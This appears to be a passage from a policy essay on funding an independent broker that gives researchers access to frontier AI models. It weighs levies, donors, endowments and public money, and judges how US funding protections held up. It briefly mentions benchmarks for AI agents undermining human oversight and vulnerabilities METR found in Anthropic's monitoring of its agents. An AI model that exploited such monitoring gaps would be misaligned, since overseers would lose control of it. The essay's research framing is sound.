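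Under equal funding, either sponsor can remove half the budget by leaving. Combining a compulsory levy with a smaller public share avoids most of that risk. If the government paid a quarter of the broker's $30 million budget, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 96% to 72%. Losing the public money would cost the broker $7.5 million, which a reserve could cover for a year or two.

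### Proposals for AI

The most detailed proposal is Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory pooled fund, which would pay evaluators. Drawing on the economics of safety regulation, they argue that companies should pay to have their products' risks studied, because companies know more about those risks than anyone else and may spend too little on understanding them.

Under the plan, one body licenses evaluators, and a separately governed administrator collects the money, assigns the evaluators and pays them. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern the administrator. A developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't choose a replacement. A publicly accountable body approves the budget and fees, and the administrator publishes an independent audit every year. Developers pay in advance on a sliding scale based on how much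 evaluation their models are likely to need. Pooled payment was only one part of the successful audit reform in Gujarat, so it's unclear how much the pool itself would achieve.

The plan would need several changes to suit a broker. Charging developers by workload makes sense for evaluators, whose work depends on what developers release. But a broker's work depends on what researchers propose, and charging developers more when more researchers want to study their models would bring back the problem with user fees. Charging each developer a share of its revenue avoids this. The administrator would also no longer need to assign evaluators, since researchers propose their own studies and the broker chooses among them.

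Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts, and these adapt quite well:

- The account for core evaluations would pay for secure facilities, computing and the staff who arrange access.
- The protected reserve, which pays for retesting and which neither funders nor the original evaluators can veto, would cover replications and second opinions on refused proposals.
- The account for shared methods and new entrants would help teams without the money for security checks or specialist engineers.
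- Public reporting would include a list of refusals and the reasons for them.
- Administration would include an appeals panel.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary levy in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund. They estimated this at about $10–50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate those who work with a single company, and give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference. They wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law.

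This plan could start sooner than a levy, and its contribution rate would raise far more than a broker needs. But a company could leave at any time. Basing contributions on capital spending also fits the industry imperfectly, because a developer that rents its computing has little capital spending of its own, while its cloud provider has a great deal.

None of the recent American audit measures appears to include a pooled fund, judging by the comparison that Kalkar and colleagues made of them in autumn 2026:

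| Measure | What it requires | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Evaluators that want the state's designation must qualify; no developer has to hire one | Presumably whoever chooses to commission an evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Yearly audits of large developers from 2028, by competent and "financially independent" auditors | Presumably the developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress) | Assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce | Presumably the developer |

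Illinois will have to decide what "financially independent" means. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, the phrase can hardly rule out the audit fee. It may rule out only shareholdings, consulting work and other ties, as American rules for financial auditors mostly do. The developer could then replace an auditor it dislikes. A levy would prevent this, and Illinois could add one without changing who must be audited.

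These laws would not fund a broker. At most, they pay for someone to answer a question the state has set, such as whether a developer manages catastrophic risks properly, while a broker supports research on questions that nobody in government has thought of. Legislators may find it harder to justify charging companies for this, because the companies would not get a certificate in return. It may be easiest to add a broker's budget to a fund that already pays for compulsory audits.

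### Objections to a levy

Developers might resent the levy and respond by offering worse access, and a levy on its own gives a broker no means of stopping them. Discounts for developers that open their models, or surcharges for those that refuse, would be far too small to work as incentives. Halving OpenAI's bill in the four-payer example would save it about $7.4 million, and even a tenfold surcharge would cost it only 0.2% of revenue. The law therefore needs a separate duty to give access, with its own deadlines and penalties.

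A related worry is that two companies paying nearly all of a broker's budget will expect a say in running it. Under a levy they can't withhold money to get their way, but they can lobby whoever approves the budget. Stigler's logic suggests that two large payers will organise more easily than thousands of small ones. But neither would save enough from a budget cut to justify much effort. They would be more likely to lobby over an embarrassing study, which they could also do if taxpayers funded the broker.

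A levy proportional to revenue, with an exemption for small developers, does little to protect large companies from small ones, contrary to another criticism of levies. The PCAOB has moved in the same direction by raising its threshold for companies from $25 million to $75 million, according to a rule change filed with the SEC. A hard threshold creates a small jump, because a developer that reached $500 million in the example would suddenly owe about $106,000. Charging only on revenue above the threshold removes the jump. The cost of giving access safely, including secure facilities and staff time, is a greater danger to small developers. The broker could reduce that danger by using part of the levy to help them with these costs.

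The objection about legal authority is the most serious in the United States. Atkins said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", and a broker's levy would too. American agencies can charge payers for benefits they receive, but only a legislature can tax. A developer gets little direct benefit when an outsider studies its model, so no agency could safely create the levy by itself. Congress could, and it has given agencies considerable room to set the amounts of other levies. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the charge that telephone companies pay to subsidise service in poor and rural areas, even though a private company calculates the amounts and a regulator approves them.

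A state could pass its own levy, but Congress might override it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would displace some state laws on AI governance. California and Illinois would also have to decide how much of a developer's worldwide revenue a levy could fairly cover, a question states already face in corporate taxation.

A legislature unwilling to impose a levy could offer developers something in return for paying. Ball proposes such a bargain for private oversight bodies, in which developers that opt in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection might be worth far more to a developer than $15 million a year, so most would probably accept. But people harmed by the misuse would lose a claim against the developer, and so would in effect help fund the broker.

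## Philanthropic money

Donors can pay for a broker without waiting for a legislature or asking a developer. The case for relying on them is that their money arrives quickly, comes without a contract with a developer, and isn't controlled by governments. Each of these claims is partly true.

METR is the best evidence that philanthropic money can be raised quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought roughly $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles that figure to get an annual total, which probably overstates METR's income because commitments may cover several years.

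Funding does not guarantee that a broker can hire the staff it needs. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and in September it was struggling to find enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A new broker would need many of the same specialists. Quick funding can also arrive too early, as it did at Social Science One.

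A broker funded by donors doesn't have to rely on a developer's payments, but it is still bound by the developer's access agreements. One such agreement let OpenAI review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also gets free computing from developers, which it uses for both engineering and testing. Donors can pay for some of this computing instead, and one gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026. A donor-funded broker can still get deep access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's by October.

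Developers also unintentionally raise a broker's costs when they raise the salaries they pay. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff and that their soaring pay makes recruitment depend partly on fundraising.

Governments don't approve foundations' grants, but they can tax and investigate the foundations. The House budget bill of May 2025 would have closed the PCAOB and raised the tax on the largest American foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%. The Senate dropped the tax increase. Foundations also can't make a government lift its restrictions on a model.

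### Who pays for independent evaluation

METR's named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, several pooled funds and AISI. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, publishes a list of gifts of $70,000 or more. Its largest recent donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures.

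The amounts below come from METR's *Updates*, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and Epoch AI's *Funders*.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Audacious Project | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| METR | Many donors | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $8.5 million | April 2025 |
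| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $2.7 million to track data centres | March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million for general support | October 2026 |

Coefficient's share of all philanthropic money for AI evaluation is unknown, because nobody seems to have published a total. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient by name, though it ends with "many others".

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, to the evaluator and its funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside evaluations, and this funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so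 it could miss hidden donors and ties.

### Donors who worry about the same risks

Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. A few like-minded donors could steer a broker toward their views without ever mentioning a particular study.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for improving AI evaluations. It would consider new benchmarks only if they tested AI agents for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as conducting cyberattacks or undermining human oversight. A benchmark for whether a hiring chatbot treats men and women differently would not have qualified. A donor is entitled to choose its cause, and the rest of the call was broader, covering the science of evaluation in general and better access for outside evaluators, which is close to a broker's work.

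A broker could lose much of its budget at once if its donors leave for the same cause. Suppose ten donors each pay $3 million of a $30 million budget, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The broker's expected loss is $3 million a year. If the donors decide independently, the chance that at least five leave in the same year is about one in 600. If they all follow the same advisers, and so stay or leave together, the expected loss is still $3 million, but there is a 10% chance that the broker loses its whole budget that year. Real donors would fall somewhere between these two cases.

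Some donors have other interests. Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI — Total Funding Raised*, a second-hand source, records that in October 2025 a coalition of foundations committed $500 million over five years. The coalition's priorities extend well beyond evaluation and include democracy, education and work. But a broker that raised some of its money from the coalition would be less subject to a single view of which risks matter.

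Shared staff can also make donors and recipients think alike. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published conditions for embedded evaluations. He found that many of them had staff or board members who had worked for AI companies, for other organisations in the group, or for charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Bak-Coleman calls his map of these connections incomplete, and some overlap is unavoidable in a small field. A broker can limit the effect by choosing referees from outside its donors' circle and accepting only gifts that donors can't earmark. METR's *Why donate?* explains that gifts to it through the platform every.org are already unrestricted.

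### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund the charities behind METR, which evaluates Anthropic. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. Protos also cited Forbes estimates that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake of at most 0.8% into a non-profit vehicle. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

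Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Both statements could be true and still leave a conflict of interest, because the foundation can give more when Anthropic does well. If a $7.7 billion stake lost a fifth of its value, a foundation that gave away 5% of its assets each year would have about $77 million less to give annually, more than twice the budget of a $30 million broker.

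However, none of this shows capture. A single study is unlikely to reduce Anthropic's value by a fifth, and an owner of less than 1% has much less reason to protect the company than its managers do. The link to METR is also unproven. METR's list names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, though it includes pooled funds, which have their own donors. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including several new vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

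METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a lower standard. The test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading the details of a conflict. He doubts that these evaluators would pass, and asks how people would feel if oil companies and their evaluators had the same backers. He also compares the evaluators to a tobacco foundation, but Philip Morris itself funded that foundation, whereas Moskovitz is a minority investor.

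The tobacco comparison suits the OpenAI Foundation better. The foundation controls OpenAI and, after the company's reorganisation in October 2025, held about 26% of its shares, then worth around $130 billion. A broker should treat the foundation's gifts as gifts from the developer, with the same limits on their share of the budget.

Donors usually answer such concerns with disclosure and recusal. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relationships and financial interests and to update the list at least once a year. Under the version of the policy published by Open Philanthropy, its lawyers then decide what each conflict requires. They may inform the other people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the case. These measures suit personal conflicts, such as when a grant officer's wife works for a developer. They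 can't remove a conflict that comes from the foundation's own shares in a developer, since the foundation has the same financial interest whoever approves the grant. The foundation could sell the shares, or pay the broker a fixed sum several years in advance so that the shares' later value didn't affect the broker's funding.

Regranting puts some distance between donors and recipients, because donors pay into a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. But readers may then not be able to tell whose money a recipient is using, so a broker should ask pooled funds to name their largest donors.

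METR now refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from developers' staff if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. The new rule probably costs METR a lot of money, because some of the employees it excludes are both wealthy and worried about AI. It's still a good rule for a broker, since an employee with shares has a financial interest in which studies go ahead. As worded, though, it doesn't cover former employees, who may have kept their shares.

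### Grants that end

Donors also change their priorities. Coefficient's call for evaluation proposals closed on 14 April 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*. An earlier call for benchmarks of AI agents, opened in November 2023, was by then on hiatus, though applicants could still turn to a more general call. A research group can adapt to such changes, but a broker would find it harder because it would have researchers in the middle of studies and agreements with developers to keep. Social Science One's funders left it after less than two years.

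Long, unrestricted grants are a good option. Coefficient's $22.7 million grant to Epoch was for general support, so Epoch can spend it on whatever it thinks most useful. But a gift of that size makes the recipient more dependent on one donor. A broker could instead ask several donors to commit money three years ahead and extend the commitment by a year annually. If one lost interest, the broker would still have the money already promised and time to find a replacement.

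### What an endowment would cost

An endowment would end the need for renewals. The broker would invest a large gift and spend a fixed percentage of it each year. The capital it needs is its annual budget divided by that percentage:

- At a 5% payout, $30 million ÷ 0.05 = $600 million.
- At a 4% payout, $30 million ÷ 0.04 = $750 million.

A 4% payout is safer than a 5% payout. If the investments return 7% a year and inflation is 2.5%, the real return is about 4.4%. The fund would then grow slightly in real terms with a 4% payout, but shrink by about 0.6% a year with a 5% payout, so after 30 years the broker could buy about a sixth less. A market crash is a more immediate problem. If the $750 million fund lost 30% of its value, a 4% payout would fall from $30 million to $21 million. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over three years would keep it at $27 million in the first year.

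These estimates assume that the broker's costs rise with ordinary inflation, which is doubtful while AI companies are bidding up salaries. If costs rose by 6% a year, the fund's annual return would be only about one percentage point higher, and a permanent endowment would need to be more than $3 billion.

Few donors can afford even the smaller sums. Good Ventures had $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, according to Protos. If it gave away 5% of that in a year, it would have $505 million for all its causes. A $600 million endowment would exceed that amount, as well as the Humanity AI coalition's entire five-year commitment. Donors who can afford an endowment may not want to fund one. A donor who expects the next ten years to be the most dangerous has little reason to pay for a broker in 2060, and a donor who endows a broker gives up the power to stop paying if it does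 badly.

A fund that runs out after ten years is easier to justify. With the same 4.4% real return, about $240 million would provide $30 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for a decade. That is less than half of what an endowment would need. But the broker would have to secure new money well before the fund ran out. Otherwise, its next donor would have the same growing leverage over it that Meta has over its Oversight Board.

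Some of the donors best able to afford an endowment became rich from AI. A $600 million endowment would be less than 0.5% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its October 2025 value, and about 8% of the highest estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake. If such a donor paid in shares, the broker would own part of a company whose models it was supposed to open to critics. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A broker should apply the same rule to its endowment and ask donors to sell their shares in developers before they give.

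## Public money and changes of government

Few donors could endow a broker, but a government could easily pay for one. The $30 million broker from the earlier examples would cost about 1.6% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, for fiscal year 2026. A legislature provides such money through appropriations, usually one year at a time.

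Once a researcher publishes a finding about a model, everyone can use it, whether or not they helped pay for it, so no single company or donor has much reason to fund the work. Economists call such research a public good, and taxes commonly pay for public goods. Public funding also gives voters some control over a broker that they wouldn't have over a foundation with unelected trustees, because legislators can question the broker's director and voters can replace the legislators. A government also doesn't lose sales when a study embarrasses a developer, as the developer itself could.

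That last advantage is limited because governments have commercial aims too. NIST (2026) justified a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its unit for testing AI models, partly by America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A broker funded partly to serve that goal might hesitate to support a study that made an American product look bad.

The bigger problem is that each new government can redirect the money or stop it. Legislators have invented several devices to prevent this.

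| Device | How it protects an institution | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Only a new law can abolish the institution | The government leaves it open without staff or money |
| Advance or multi-year appropriation | Legislators vote money for years that have not begun | They cancel it before the treasury pays it out |
| Funding outside the annual budget | The institution needs no yearly vote | Its new head declines to draw the money |
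| Fixed terms and limits on dismissal | A new government must wait for vacancies | A court strikes down the limits |
| Non-profit status | Ministers can't give orders to a private body | The body still lives on public money |
| Several public funders | The others keep paying when one stops | Each funder adds its own conditions |
| A host outside government | A university or charity employs the staff | The government ends the host's contract |

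Since January 2025 the Trump administration has tested most of these devices by trying to close or shrink institutions that Congress set up. All the cases come from one country and one unusually determined government, so they are better evidence of how these devices fail than of how often a broker would need them.

### Money voted in advance

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. CPB was a private non-profit, and Congress voted its budget two years ahead so that politicians could not immediately punish a programme they disliked. In spring 2025 it expected $535 million for each of the next two fiscal years.

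When Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in May 2025 to stop funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS, CPB replied that, as a non-profit, it was not a federal agency under his authority. On 3 June he asked Congress for a rescission, a law that cancels money Congress has already approved and needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. Trump signed it on 24 July, 51 days after his request, cancelling two years of CPB's advance funding.

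CPB laid off most of its staff that autumn, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026, according to TV Technology's *Board Votes to Dissolve Corporation for Public Broadcasting*. The board could have kept CPB dormant in case a later Congress restored its funding, but decided against this because a dormant CPB "could have become vulnerable to future political manipulation or misuse", according to its statement in Legal Reader's *CPB Board Votes to Dissolve Organization*. A broker that held confidential agreements with developers would have even more reason to worry about who might take it over if it went dormant.

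In June 2026 House appropriators again left out federal money that public broadcasters had requested (Jacobson, 2026, *House Appropriations Committee Shuns Public Broadcasting Again*). Many local stations have survived because they also had donors. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) describes a presenter at South Dakota Public Broadcasting who lost her job and her programme when the federal money stopped, then returned as a podcaster after listeners gave generously. CPB depended on federal money and had no listeners of its own to ask for donations. A broker would be in a similar position, since few members of the public would notice if it closed.

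Advance funding can fail even after the money has left the Treasury. The Environmental Protection Agency had placed about $20 billion in accounts at Citibank for non-profit groups to lend to clean-energy projects. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law rescinded only the programme money that the government had not yet committed to a recipient. But the agency had already frozen the accounts, and it then terminated the grants.

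In August 2026, six of ten judges on a federal appeals court found that the EPA's termination of climate grants was probably unlawful (Los Angeles Times, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*, 2026). The other four thought Congress's repeal of the programme mattered more (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump’s EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants*, 2026). The court still kept the money on hold so that the EPA could ask the Supreme Court to step in. By then, the groups had gone about 17 months without their money. A broker that spent $30 million a year would need $42.5 million in reserve to last that long (17 × $2.5 million).

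### A contract that almost lapsed

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) numbers publicly known software flaws so that security teams around the world can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a federal contract. Although MITRE is a respected organisation outside government, the programme's funding was not secure in April 2025.

Shortly before the contract was due to expire on 16 April, MITRE warned CVE's board that the money might stop. After a day of alarm in the industry, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. This worked because the option was already in the contract and an official could use it within hours. A broker could ask for a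 similar clause with a longer extension, and for a requirement that the government give months of notice before funding stops.

CISA has since promised to keep paying MITRE beyond the 11 months. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even CVE's board had not seen the new contract. Nobody outside CISA and MITRE could therefore tell how long the programme's funding was secure.

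In June 2026 members of Congress planned to write CISA's role into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials worried that a rigid law would make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, August 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The same worry applies to a broker, because a statute that listed today's forms of access to models might be out of date within two years. It would be safer for the statute to fix the broker's purpose, funding and appeals, and leave the forms of access to rules that the broker can change. Even then, the statute wouldn't guarantee money, since Congress votes on that separately.

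In September, CISA published its own plan for the governance of CVE and the quality of its records. The plan sets no deadlines, according to a security consultant quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). The same article repeats an older criticism that the programme is a single point of failure. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical of the plan for more technical reasons. CVE still depends mainly on CISA's willingness to renew a single contract.

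### Funding outside the annual budget

Congress tried harder to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders. The director requests the money the bureau needs, up to a legal limit, from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so its funding does not depend on a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

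The weak point in this arrangement was that the bureau had to request its money. Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau in February 2025, and Vought said he wanted to close it. That November the Justice Department issued an opinion that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve was then losing money, so on this reading the bureau had nothing to draw. The bureau stopped asking for funds and warned that it would run out of money early in 2026, according to Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026).

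On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the administration to keep funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. She wrote that neither the law nor the Federal Reserve's willingness to pay had changed, as Sneed (2025) reported in *Judge rebuffs Trump administration’s latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*. A California court agreed on 13 March 2026, according to *A Win for Consumers* (2026) by NCRC, one of the groups that brought that case. An Oregon court followed on 25 September, in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. It was the first of the three courts to find that the refusal to fund the bureau also violated the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). By then the administration had suspended the policy, which had almost shut the bureau, as Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects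 CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reported.

In June 2026 a federal appeals court also blocked the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of CFPB staff (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The administration has since proposed laying off about half of the remaining staff. The appeals court declined to approve this plan immediately and sent it to a trial judge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

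The bureau still exists, although its own head tried to close it. It survived in large part because its funding comes from outside the annual budget, so the administration could not simply wait for an appropriation to run out. But an agency can survive while doing very little, and the bureau has spent nearly two years in court. Congress also cut its funding limit by almost half in July 2025 without any legal difficulty.

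The law funding a broker could remove the weak step by ordering a fixed payment, adjusted for inflation, on a fixed date, without anyone having to request it. The law should also avoid terms like "combined earnings" that a hostile lawyer can reinterpret.

### Dismissing the people in charge

Some laws are meant to protect an institution by giving its leaders fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissing them. Most of this protection is no longer available in the United States. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump cited none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that he had acted lawfully and that the limits were unconstitutional, as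 National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains.

The ruling left one possible exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". It is uncertain whether a broker would qualify. A broker that asks developers for access and passes it on to researchers can fairly claim to exercise no government power. That claim would be much weaker if the law let the broker compel developers to provide access, but a legal right to access is the best remedy for supply dependence. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving a regulator the power to compel access and letting the broker choose the researchers.

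The US Institute of Peace shows how uncertain the exception is. Congress founded it in 1984 as an independent non-profit to study and help resolve conflicts abroad, and limited the grounds on which a president could dismiss its board members. The institute regulated nobody, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed most of the board anyway. The three remaining members, who held their seats because of their government jobs, installed a new president of the institute. Staff from the administration's cost-cutting team took over the building, and most of the institute's employees lost their jobs.

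Judge Beryl Howell ruled in May 2025 that the takeover was unlawful, partly because she thought the institute did not exercise executive power. In June an appeals panel suspended her ruling, reasoning that the institute probably did exercise such power through its work in foreign affairs. The administration kept control while the appeal continued, and in December the State Department put Trump's name on the building. The institute's statute, non-profit status and limits on dismissals had delayed the takeover by only a few weeks.

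The leaders of Voice of America, the government-funded international broadcaster, fared better. Under a 2021 law, nobody can remove its director without the approval of an advisory board. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, which left it unable to approve anything. In November 2026 a unanimous appeals panel found that officials had therefore acted unlawfully in trying to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

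At the Institute of Peace, a few government officials could act as the whole board after the other members had gone. At Voice of America, the board lost its power to act, so the director, Abramowitz, kept his protection. A broker should therefore have a high quorum and no seats reserved for officials, which would be easy to arrange. It would be better still if the president did not appoint the board at all. Universities and scholarly societies could choose its members instead. Even so, the Voice of America ruling restored little more than Abramowitz's title. He and about 1,300 colleagues had gone on indefinite leave in 2025 when Trump cut the broadcaster's work, and the ruling did not settle its future.

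Courts are still deciding how broadly the Slaughter ruling applies. On 17 November 2026, an appeals panel in Washington heard arguments about Trump's removal of members of two more small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

### The budgets of the AI institutes

CAISI has depended on annual appropriations with almost no protection, but its budget has survived a change of government. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reported that, for that year, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million of it on CAISI, which left CAISI without a guaranteed minimum.

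For fiscal 2027 the figures go in several directions:

- The administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million (NIST's own figure for its current size) to $28 million.
- The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, which is $119 million less than before, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.
- The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans doesn't mention CAISI.
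- A separate bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law, which a House committee advanced in June, would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covered the vote.

Authorising money only allows Congress to appropriate it later. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect because nobody could yet say exactly what it needed. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A temporary law continues funding until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels, so CAISI is presumably still operating on about $10 million a year.

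CAISI's experience is partly reassuring for a broker. The new administration did not want to close it, and both parties support it. But the administration could change CAISI's remit, and stop it from publishing its assessments, without changing its budget. A stable budget is therefore poor evidence that an institution is still doing the job legislators originally funded it to do.

Annual votes can also protect an institution from a president. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by 57%. Congress gave it $8.8 billion, slightly less than the $9.1 billion it got the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. These votes protect an agency's total budget much better than they protect individual grants, because an administration can cancel projects without changing the total.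 ICPSR, the Michigan archive, lost federal grants in this way.

AISI, the British counterpart, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If CAISI has $10 million a year, AISI has a little under $60 million. AISI's money comes from a government department whose budget the Treasury sets for several years at once. The spending review of June 2025 fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their investment budgets until March 2030.

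The day-to-day settlement is very useful for hiring people and signing long contracts, which a broker would have to do, but it offers less protection against a new government. Parliament still has to approve the money each year, and the Treasury planned another review for 2027 that could revise the later years. The next general election must take place by August 2029, and the settlement ends just before a new government is likely to need one. A Conservative government founded AISI in 2023 and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, but Labour supported its work.

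### What held up

The devices worked much better against a president acting alone than against a president with a majority in Congress. Courts stopped the administration from cutting off the CFPB's funding, and ruled against it over the clean-energy grants and the director of Voice of America. In each case judges could rely on a law that Congress had not fully repealed. When Congress acted, as it did with CPB and with the CFPB's funding limit, no device made much difference, because a legislature can undo what an earlier one did. Advance funding at least forced the administration to win a public vote, which it would have lost if two more senators had voted against it.

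Protection in court also depends on having someone who can sue. The CFPB's defenders included its staff union, consumer groups and 22 states. But an appeals panel ruled that non-profits that lost foreign aid had no right to challenge the president's withholding of the money, and that only the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could, according to TRT World's *US appeals court allows Trump to cut billions in foreign aid*. A broker's statute could give researchers with approved projects an explicit right to sue if the government withholds the broker's money.

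Lawsuits take time, so the broker would also need a reserve. Suppose it spends $30 million a year supporting 100 projects, each lasting two years, and stops accepting new ones when its funding stops. If its costs fall in line with the number of projects still running, finishing them all takes two years and costs about $30 million, because on average half of them are still running (2 × $30 million × 0.5). Some costs, such as that of a secure facility, won't fall that fast, so the total would be higher. A reserve of a little more than one year's budget would protect every researcher already at work, and would last longer than the 17 months that the clean-energy groups had waited. A host outside government should hold the reserve in an account that no agency can freeze without going to court.

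Funding from several governments would spread the risk, as funding from several donors does, because the governments would rarely all turn hostile in the same year. None of the American cases tested this arrangement. The governments would also have to agree on which countries' researchers to admit.

### The case against too much protection

All of this protection makes officials less directly accountable to voters. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in Slaughter that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own, and thus must be responsible to him", quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). People can't vote against a commissioner with a seven-year term as they can against a president. Justice Sotomayor replied in her dissent that Congress may limit the grounds for dismissal. Congress is elected too, so an institution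 outside a president's control may still answer to voters through the legislature.

Her reply is a strong argument for protection from a president but a weaker one for protection from the legislature's yearly scrutiny. The lawyer Alan Kaplinsky, whose firm advises financial companies, argues in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) that if the CFPB needs money, it should ask Congress for an appropriation. The three courts rejected his reading of the statute, but his suggestion is reasonable in principle, because an institution that never has to ask for money does not have to explain how it spent what it already received.

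Fixed terms and guaranteed funding would also make it harder for a government to reform a broker that developers had captured. And a government might have good reasons to change a broker's priorities, for instance to pay for more research on how chatbots affect children.

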